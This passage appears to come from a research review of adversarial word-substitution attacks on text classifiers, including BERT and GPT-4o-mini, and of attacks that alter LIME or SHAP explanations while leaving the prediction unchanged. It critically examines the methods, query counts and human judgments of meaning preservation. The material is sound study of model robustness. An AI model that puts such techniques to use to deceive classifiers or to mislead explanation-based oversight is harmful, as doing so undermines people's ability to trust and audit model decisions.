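Inserting a word may change a text's correct label. For example, adding "enjoy" before a lukewarm sentence could make a reader think the writer liked the film. Bayer and colleagues therefore tested two optional filters. The count filter discards a word if inserting it changes the prediction for more than 30% of the texts in a class, on the assumption that such a word also affects the correct label. The indicator filter also applies LIME to correctly classified texts and discards a word if it explains more than 1% of the correct predictions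 for a class.

Two people then labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts for each dataset. The altered texts came from LIME with the indicator filter. On film reviews, the annotators agreed with the intended label for 88% of the original texts and 75% of the altered ones. Agreement was 86% and 73% for deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and 90% and 78% for deciding whether a sentence answers a question. On two of the three inference test sets, agreement was higher for the altered texts.

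Bayer and colleagues conclude that the insertions change the meaning in only a few cases. But with 100 texts of each kind, chance would not usually produce a gap of 12 or 13 points. On three of the datasets, the inserted word seems to have made about one in eight altered texts wrong or unclear.

### "Strain", "q" and the words from SHAP

The most striking word was "strain", which changed the prediction for 1,511 positive film texts to negative when put at the beginning. It occurred in 70 negative and 36 positive training examples. Bayer and colleagues call the word semantically neutral and attribute the effect to this imbalance.

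The numbers only partly support this. If half of the training examples were negative, 70 out of 106 would give a $z$ of 3.3, which is a fairly weak association. The training set also consists largely of phrases cut from the same sentences, so the 106 examples may come from a much smaller number of reviews. Other words on the list were more one-sided but changed fewer predictions:

| Inserted word | Change | Predictions changed | Negative training examples | Positive training examples |
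|---|---|---|---|---|
| strain | Positive to negative | 1,511 | 70 | 36 |
| slaps | Positive to negative | 849 | 52 | 23 |
| pedestrian | Positive to negative | 778 | 13 | 3 |
| earnest | Negative to positive | 397 | 42 | 96 |
| innocence | Negative to positive | 346 | 17 | 28 |
| provides | Negative to positive | 260 | 3 | 63 |

Of the training examples containing "provides", 95% are positive, yet the word changed the fewest predictions. Skew in the training data therefore can't be the only reason these words have an effect, and what the network learned about them in pretraining may matter more. Several of the words also aren't neutral. "Pedestrian" means dull when a critic uses it about a film, and "strain" suggests effort.

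The texts for this test came from a tenth of the training data, or about 7,000 examples. If half were positive, "strain" changed the prediction for roughly two in five of the positive examples. The count filter would have discarded it as a genuinely negative word.

All six words are content words, so they are evidence of model artefacts and dataset regularities in general, but not of a dependence on function words. The same is true of the letter "q", which has even less bearing on the label than "the" but isn't a function word. Placing "q" before a sentence about civil disobedience made the classifier wrongly label the sentence as answering a question.

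Bayer and colleagues found that the words SHAP selected had little meaning with respect to the label, which may be the closest *XAI-Attack* comes to discussing function words. They don't list these words, which could include "the" and "of" as well as neutral nouns. The finding also doesn't show whether the classifier depended on the words or SHAP merely ranked them highly. SHAP had only labels to work with, so its estimates may have been noisy.

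The retraining results suggest that SHAP's words were less useful than LIME's. Bayer and colleagues trained new classifiers with the altered texts added and tested them on Adversarial GLUE, a collection of texts that other people had made with different attacks. The baseline had the same ordinary training texts but no altered ones. These are the accuracies on film reviews (SST-2), inference (RTE), duplicate questions (QQP) and question answering (QNLI):

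| Altered texts added | SST-2 | RTE | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 58.0% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
| LIME, no filter | 45.9% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 65.5% |
| LIME, indicator filter | 45.3% | 64.2% | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| LIME, count filter | 38.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% | 63.5% |
| SHAP, no filter | 39.2% | 46.9% | 56.4% | 50.7% |

LIME's words helped most when none were filtered out, though some of them must have changed the correct label. The printed accuracies on QQP all fit a test set of 78 question pairs, so the gain of 23 points there would be only 18 pairs. With SHAP's words, the classifier did worse than the baseline on RTE and QNLI. This could happen if SHAP ranked some words highly by mistake, because the classifier would learn to ignore words it had never relied on and gain nothing.

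Training with the indicator-filtered texts lowered accuracy on the ordinary versions of these four tasks by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Bayer and colleagues attribute this to biases that the training and test data share. For example, "strain" occurs three times in the ordinary film test, always in a negative text, so a classifier that unlearns the word's association with negative texts can only lose accuracy on those three.

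Insertion would also be a simple way to test function words. A tester could add "the", "of" or "this" to the start of thousands of texts, count how many predictions change, and then repeat the test with rare neutral nouns. Both kinds of word would make the sentences slightly odd, so oddness alone would be unlikely to explain a difference between the two counts.

### Attacks and detectors of 2025 and 2026

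More recent work has not settled the question. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, used SHAP to attack BERT and two large language models, OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini. Their attack tries to move a text from class A to a chosen class B, so it ranks each word by the difference between its two SHAP scores:

$$\Delta S(w) = S_A(w) - S_B(w)$$

GPT-4o-mini was asked to give the label as a single digit, and SHAP scores were calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the digits. In one news report about school funding, the word "state" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.040. Replacing it with "commonwealth" changed the predicted topic from world news to business.

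Gniewkowski and colleagues mention no stop word filter, but their method may exclude most function words anyway. One version replaces words with synonyms from plWordNet, a database similar to WordNet that would have no synonyms for "the". The method also ranks words by their average score over a separate sample of 100 news texts. If "the" supports a label in some texts and counts against it in others, its average will be close to zero even when its score is large in every text. Averaging would not remove a regular association between "the" and one topic.

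The other version deletes letters, so it could alter "the" as easily as "state". The paper does not break down the altered words by word class, so its results can't show whether this happened.

Success rates were low. On the news test set, replacing synonyms changed 2.3% of BERT's correct predictions, 7.4% of OpenChat's and 7.7% of GPT-4o-mini's. Deleting letters changed 3.0%, 7.9% and 7.7%, respectively. TextFooler had reduced BERT's accuracy on news texts from 94.2% to 12.5%, but it ranks words separately for every text and allows larger changes than Gniewkowski and colleagues, who required the old and new sentences to be at least 95% similar. The gap is therefore weak evidence about SHAP, and even weaker evidence about stop words.

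Work on defences still depends on the older attacks. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built a detector that masks the 20 most important words in a text and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. They describe no stop word filter for the detector, so those words can include "the". But they trained and tested it on texts from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which date from 2018 to 2020.

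Using gradient scores, the detector identified TextFooler's texts with 86% to 92% accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. TextFooler didn't change stop words in any of these texts, so the figures don't show whether the detector would notice a text whose only change was from "the" to "this".

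## How do attacks and explanations diverge when content words are changed?

An importance score measures how the prediction changes when a word is removed, while an attack's success depends on how the prediction changes under the best permitted replacement. A word can therefore strongly affect the prediction and still be hard to attack if the classifier treats all its synonyms alike.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a superb and moving film" a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and the attacker may choose between two near-synonyms for each adjective:

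| Word | Probability without it | Deletion score | Probability with each replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.60 | 0.30 | "excellent" 0.91, "magnificent" 0.89 |
| moving | 0.80 | 0.10 | "touching" 0.88, "affecting" 0.45 |

"Superb" has the higher deletion score, but its best replacement lowers the probability by only 0.01. "Affecting" lowers it by 0.45 and changes the label. If $C_i$ is the set of permitted replacements for word $i$, the largest drop an attacker can get from that word is

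$$A_i = F_y(X) - \min_{w \in C_i} F_y(X_{i \to w}) = D_i + \Big(F_y(X_{\setminus i}) - \min_{w \in C_i} F_y(X_{i \to w})\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the further drop in probability when the replacement word fills the gap. It is −0.29 for "superb", because "magnificent" restores nearly all the probability lost by deletion, and +0.35 for "moving", because this classifier treats "affecting" as negative.

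In this example, ranking by importance leads to an unnecessary word change as well as extra queries. TextFooler keeps a replacement that lowers the probability even slightly, so it would change "superb" to "magnificent" before it reached "moving", even though changing "moving" alone would be enough.

The same applies to function words. In the earlier example "the film is not good", replacing "the" with "this" lowered the probability far less than deleting it did. So an article such as "the" that ranks near the top may be almost useless to an attacker, even one who doesn't filter out stop words.

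### Ranking words with a different classifier

An attack that needs only a rough idea of which words matter may not have to get it from its target. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trains a substitute model on similar texts and uses its word scores instead. In the substitute, a selector network picks a fixed number of words from each text, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. After training, the attacker discards the second network and ranks the words in the target's texts by the selector's raw scores, without querying the target. The attack then replaces words much as TextFooler does.

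In each cell below, TextFooler's figure comes first and Explain2Attack's second. IMDB reviews average 215 words and the short film reviews 20.

| Target and texts | Accuracy left | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 11.88% / 11.32% | 980.5 / 873.5 | 18.7 / 22 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 13.59% / 13.34% | 181.6 / 184.1 | 4.2 / 4.8 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 0.60% / 0.61% | 444 / 404.5 | 5.8 / 9.1 |
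| LSTM, IMDB | 0.04% / 0.06% | 500.2 / 440.5 | 7.6 / 11.3 |

TextFooler and Explain2Attack succeed about equally often. TextFooler needs roughly 215 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review. Explain2Attack ranks them with a substitute model instead, but it used only 107 fewer queries in total against BERT, so it must have used about 108 more on replacements. On the short reviews, the extra replacement queries cancelled out the whole saving. Explain2Attack also changed 14% to 57% more words in all eight combinations of target and dataset that Hossam and colleagues tested. The substitute's ranking seems somewhat worse for the attack, though good enough for it to succeed.

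Hossam and colleagues also report queries per changed word, which fell from 52.5 to 39.7 for BERT on IMDB. That measure improves when an attack changes more words than it needs to. If Explain2Attack had changed only 18.7 words with the same number of queries, the figure would have been 46.7, so more than half of the improvement comes from the extra words. The results also use whichever substitute dataset worked best, which a real attacker would not know in advance.

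For BERT on IMDB, the best substitute dataset was Yelp reviews of businesses. The selector was trained on neither BERT's predictions nor its training texts, so its scores are unlikely to explain BERT faithfully. The attack probably works because both models rely on words such as "superb". An attack's success is therefore weak evidence that its word ranking explains the target. The ranking must still contain some information, since TextFooler was much less effective when it chose words at random.

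The algorithm printed in Hossam and colleagues' paper ranks and tries every word, with no step that removes stop words. They modified TextFooler's framework, however, so their code may have kept its stop-word filter. The attack changed only content words in the paper's four examples, which is consistent with a filter but doesn't prove there was one.

### Ranking by past success

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, rank words by the results of earlier attacks. The attacker keeps every altered text sent to the classifier and records whether it changed the label. A logistic regression on these records then identifies the words associated with success, and the attack tries the words with the highest coefficients first in the next text. Li and Yang acknowledge that this score no longer measures a word's contribution to the prediction.

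They also changed how the attack chooses synonyms. When a replacement lowers the classifier's confidence, the attack records the direction from the old word's vector to the new one. For the next word, it takes the 100 nearest neighbours and tries only the 30 that lie closest to that direction. They tested each change separately against BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Change to TextFooler | Accuracy left | Share of words changed | Queries |
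|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| New ranking | 12.1% | 8.7% | 430 |
| New choice of synonyms | 11.2% | 4.2% | 829 |
| Both | 13.4% | 6.1% | 404 |

The new ranking reduced queries by 704 per review. Computing deletion scores would take only about 215, so most of the reduction must have come from the replacement step. With deletion scores, TextFooler may try to replace important words that have no useful synonym, which can take dozens of queries without success. Words that helped in earlier attacks are likely to have a useful synonym. As with Explain2Attack, the ranking that required fewer queries led to more changed words.

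The new choice of synonyms lowered both the accuracy and the number of changed words, but the new ranking did not. That fits the idea that the replacement matters more than the rank of the original word. However, Li and Yang started from 100 neighbours, twice as many as TextFooler, so some of the gain may come from looser synonyms.

### Scoring the new word instead of the old one

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, score the word that the attacker puts in. Let $D^+$ be the texts that the classifier labels correctly. The flipping power of a word $w$ is the share of these texts whose label changes when $w$ replaces one word somewhere in the text:

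$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\big|\{(X, y) \in D^+ : F(X_{i \to w}) \neq y \text{ for some } i\}\big|}{|D^+|}$$

This resembles XAI-Attack's search for words to insert, except that the new word overwrites an old one. The measure ignores meaning and fluency.

Xu and colleagues computed exactly what share of texts each word could make BERT relabel, by trying every word of the vocabulary in every position. This took 115 hours on a graphics processor for film reviews and 197 hours for news. In film reviews, 95% of the words could each change the label of at least 12.4% of the texts, and the top 0.1% could each change up to 49.4%. For news, the figures were 6.5% and 38.7%. Putting "online" into business stories, for example, repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology news.

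The 12.4% probably reflects the overwritten words more than their replacements. If "superb" is the only praise in a sentence, almost any replacement could change the label, and the classifier might be right to change it. The flipping power of a neutral word then mostly measures how many texts depend on a single word, much as a deletion score would. Only the excess above that level can be attributed to the new word, so a value of 12% for "the" would not be evidence that the classifier depends on articles.

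Xu and colleagues' attack takes the 50 words with the highest flipping power and tries each one in every position of a text, without ranking the text's own words. Among the versions that change the label, it gives priority to those that are fluent and similar to the original. By changing one word, it succeeded on 93.5% of film reviews and 82.7% of news texts, compared with 72.4% and 65.2% for TextFooler, which could change several. Xu and colleagues counted only altered texts with a similarity above 0.8. Their fast method for estimating flipping power requires the classifier's gradients, so an attacker without access to the network would have to get the list of words from someone with access.

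### LIME against deletion scores

A more careful explanation method might still give a better ranking. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, compared LIME with deletion scores in an extended version of BeamAttack. They computed the deletion scores from the classifier's raw output after replacing each word with the mask token. The score in the table combines the success rate with similarity of meaning and spelling, and higher is better for the attacker:

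| Task and classifier | Score, LIME | Score, deletion | Queries, LIME | Queries, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, LSTM | 0.751 | 0.764 | 2,597 | 1,549 |
| News bias, LSTM | 0.891 | 0.903 | 1,529 | 666 |
| Rumours, BERT | 0.538 | 0.687 | 16,343 | 5,947 |
| Fact checking, BERT | 0.804 | 0.779 | 5,520 | 733 |
| Fact checking, RoBERTa | 0.811 | 0.811 | 557 | 112 |
| Covid-19, RoBERTa, wide search | 0.486 | 0.585 | 9,714 | 5,505 |
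| Covid-19, RoBERTa, narrow search | 0.550 | 0.532 | 1,858 | 973 |

LIME did better in three of the seven comparisons, once by only 0.0005, and used 1.7 to 7.5 times as many queries. Fazla and colleagues conclude that LIME helps against BERT and RoBERTa on some tasks. Even this limited conclusion is doubtful, because the better method changed between the two Covid-19 rows, which differ only in search width. The samples were also very small. The deletion run in the wide search, for example, seems to have used ten texts.

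LIME was limited to 500 variants of each text, instead of the usual 5,000, to save queries. This makes its estimates noisier, especially for long texts. LIME did worst on the rumours, which average 146 words. Its success rate there was 70%, compared with 90% for deletion. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well LIME would work with enough variants.

### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

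All these results count an attack as successful when the altered text passes an automatic check. In one example from Explain2Attack, the reviewer isn't sure what "this movie thinks it is about". The attack changed "movie thinks" to "cinematography concepts", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. Another replacement turned the film title "High Fidelity" into "high faithful". Hossam and colleagues say their examples preserve the meaning, but few readers would agree.

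Bad replacements can inflate an attack's success rate by producing sentences that aren't proper English. A changed prediction on such a sentence is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier. Similarly, deleting words can inflate a deletion score by leaving broken sentences.

Xu and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts still had their original label:

| Attack | News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
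| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% |
| Single high-power word | 87% | 93% |

CLARE, a 2021 attack, takes its replacements from a language model. By one count, 31% of TextFooler's altered film reviews were no longer clear examples of their original label, so a classifier that changed its answer on them may not have been wrong. The attack that uses single high-power words did best, although it doesn't look for synonyms. It leaves most of the sentence intact and can choose the position where the change does the least damage.

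Human judges found that only 7% of the extended BeamAttack's altered texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, even though the attack's automatic similarity score averaged 0.84 out of 1 on the same task and type of classifier. All the judged texts came from fact checking, and 96% of them targeted a version of RoBERTa that had been trained to resist attacks, so results might be better on other tasks. But changes of meaning undermine the result most in fact checking, because a different claim can have a different correct label.

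Fazla and colleagues suspect that the cause is how replacements are chosen. A language model fills each gap without seeing the original word, so it can propose an antonym as easily as a synonym. The search then favours the replacement that changes the classifier's output most. In one statement about a band, "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". Across the 6,503 texts where the attack succeeded, it inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times.

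Unlike most attacks, their version of BeamAttack also changed function words. In a quotation that calls fanaticism "the child of religion", it replaced "of" with "advertisement" and an earlier "that" with "page". Such examples support the usual argument for a stop word filter, but they don't count against milder changes, such as "the" to "this". The language model could also have proposed those, and they would probably have changed the output less.

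### Keeping the label and changing the explanation

An attacker may also want to leave the prediction alone and change the reasons that a user sees for it. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, built such an attack, called TextExplanationFooler. It compares the importance scores before and after a change with a distance based on their correlation $r$:

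$$d = 1 - \frac{r + 1}{2}$$

The distance between two sets of importance scores is 0 if they are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exactly opposite. The attack masks each word in turn and measures how much this changes the importance scores of the whole text. It then goes through the words in order of that change, tries up to 15 near-synonyms for each and keeps the one that increases the distance most without changing the label. It skips stop words and never uses them as replacements.

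In one attack on integrated gradients, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" in a film review lowered the correlation to 0.18. The word "and" was highlighted only in the altered review, although the attack hadn't changed it. So changing content words can be enough to make a function word look important.

Ivankay and colleagues used integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, a version that did badly on BERT in the planted-token tests and may be easy to disturb. But the attack also worked on plain gradients and attention weights, across six kinds of classifier and five datasets.

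Randomizing each step of the attack separately showed that the choice of synonym again mattered more than the order in which words were replaced, at least for attacks on explanations. Replacing words in random order made the attack slightly weaker, while choosing synonyms at random made it little better than a fully random attack.

The most frequent replacement in film reviews was "cinematographic" for "movie". Others were "conte" for "story" and, in news texts, "nouvelle" for "new". Such words are rare in English reviews and news, so a classifier will have learned little about them. This may account for some of the change in the explanation, rather than a fault in the scoring method.

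### How much does LIME change by itself?

LIME draws its variants at random, so its ranking can change even when the text doesn't. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured this variation before running their attack in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*. They explained the same predictions using between 1,000 and 7,000 variants and compared the results with explanations from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for texts of about 11 words, 84% for 29 words and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words. The differences were largest when LIME used few variants, which is another reason to doubt the BeamAttack comparison.

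Their own attack, XAIFooler, changes at most a tenth of the words in longer texts. It leaves out stop words and also the words that LIME ranks highest (the top five in film reviews), because replacing those would change the explanation trivially. As its measure of similarity it uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the top word of two lists, then the top two, the top three and so on:

$$RBO = (1-p) \sum_{d \geq 1} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

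$A_{1:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words in list $A$. The smaller $p$ is, the more the first few places count.

In one medical text, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation of a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis. The average effect was smaller. When LIME ran again on unchanged film reviews classified by BERT, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five. This fell to 80% with random replacements and 72% with XAIFooler's, so the attack removed about half a word more from the top five than LIME's own randomness did.

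Unlike Ivankay and colleagues, Burger and colleagues found that the order in which the attack changes words mattered at least as much as the choice of replacements. Choosing replacements carefully but picking the words to replace at random raised the average change in rank from 3.51 to 4.63. Picking those words carefully as well raised it to 6.11. The strict limit on changes may explain why the two findings differ, because under such a limit the order determines which words the attack changes at all. Ivankay and colleagues found that the order mattered less as their attack changed more words.

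In one of XAIFooler's examples, the attack changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. LIME removes all occurrences of a word at once, so its score for "thinking" now covered two places in the tweet instead of one. That alone could have changed the ranking, even if the classifier treated the two words identically.

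### Is the new explanation wrong?

Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations are unfaithful because they change while the predictions do not. They argue that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar texts with the same prediction. But a classifier can reach the same prediction by relying on different words, so the explanations could differ and still be faithful.

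Suppose an attacker changes "a superb and moving film" to "a fine and moving film", and the classifier gives "fine" little weight as praise. The label is still positive, but now mostly because of "moving". A faithful explanation must therefore rank "moving" first, rather than "fine". In this case, the attack exposes a weakness in the classifier, which treats two similar words very differently.

A planted word would help to tell the two cases apart. If an invented token decides the label and the attack changes only other words, a faithful score should still rank that token first. A score that ranks "and" above it after two synonym swaps is unfaithful, regardless of how the classifier uses ordinary words.

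### When a synonym counts as a different word

Some of the apparent change comes from how researchers compare explanations. The Jaccard index is the number of words two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If an attack replaces one of the top five words with a synonym that takes the same rank, the lists share four of six distinct words and the index is 0.67, although a reader would see practically the same explanation.

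Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, proposes synonymity weighting to correct this. If $M(a)$ is the word that now stands where $a$ stood, and $Syn$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, the weighted index is

$$J_W(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} Syn\big(a, M(a)\big)}{|A \cup B|}$$

An unchanged word that is still in the list counts as 1. In Burger's example, a patient feels "really sick", has a rash and is "worried". The attack changes these words to "real sickly" and "alarmed", and the two explanations are:

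| Place | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The lists share four of their ten distinct words ("rash", "body", "feeling" and "over"), so the ordinary index is 0.40. The weighted index is 0.64, so the three pairs of synonyms added 2.4 to the numerator, an average of 0.8 each. Rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.9$ rises from 0.54 to 0.85.

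Even with perfect synonyms, the weighted Jaccard index would be only 0.70 here, because the denominator still counts "worried" and "alarmed" as two words. Burger suggests subtracting the number of such pairs from the denominator, which would reduce it to seven and give an index of 6.4/7, or 0.91. In this example, the choice of denominator makes slightly more difference than the weighting.

The similarity values have the same problem here as in the attacks. Burger takes them mainly from word vectors trained on Twitter, and such vectors often place antonyms close together because antonyms appear in similar sentences. If an attack changed "good" to "bad", the weighting could hide a real change in the explanation. A thesaurus would avoid this, and Burger reports that the main findings also held with one based on WordNet. But WordNet has no entries for articles or pronouns, so that version would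 treat "the" and "this" as completely different words.

Stop words also affect the unweighted comparison. When an attack skips stop words, the same ones can appear in both lists. Suppose four of the top ten words are stop words and the attack replaces the other six with synonyms without changing the order. The Jaccard index is then 4/16, or 0.25. If the top ten had no stop words and the attack replaced all ten, the index would be zero. A scoring method that ranks many function words highly can therefore look more stable than one that ranks few, only because the attack was not allowed to change them.
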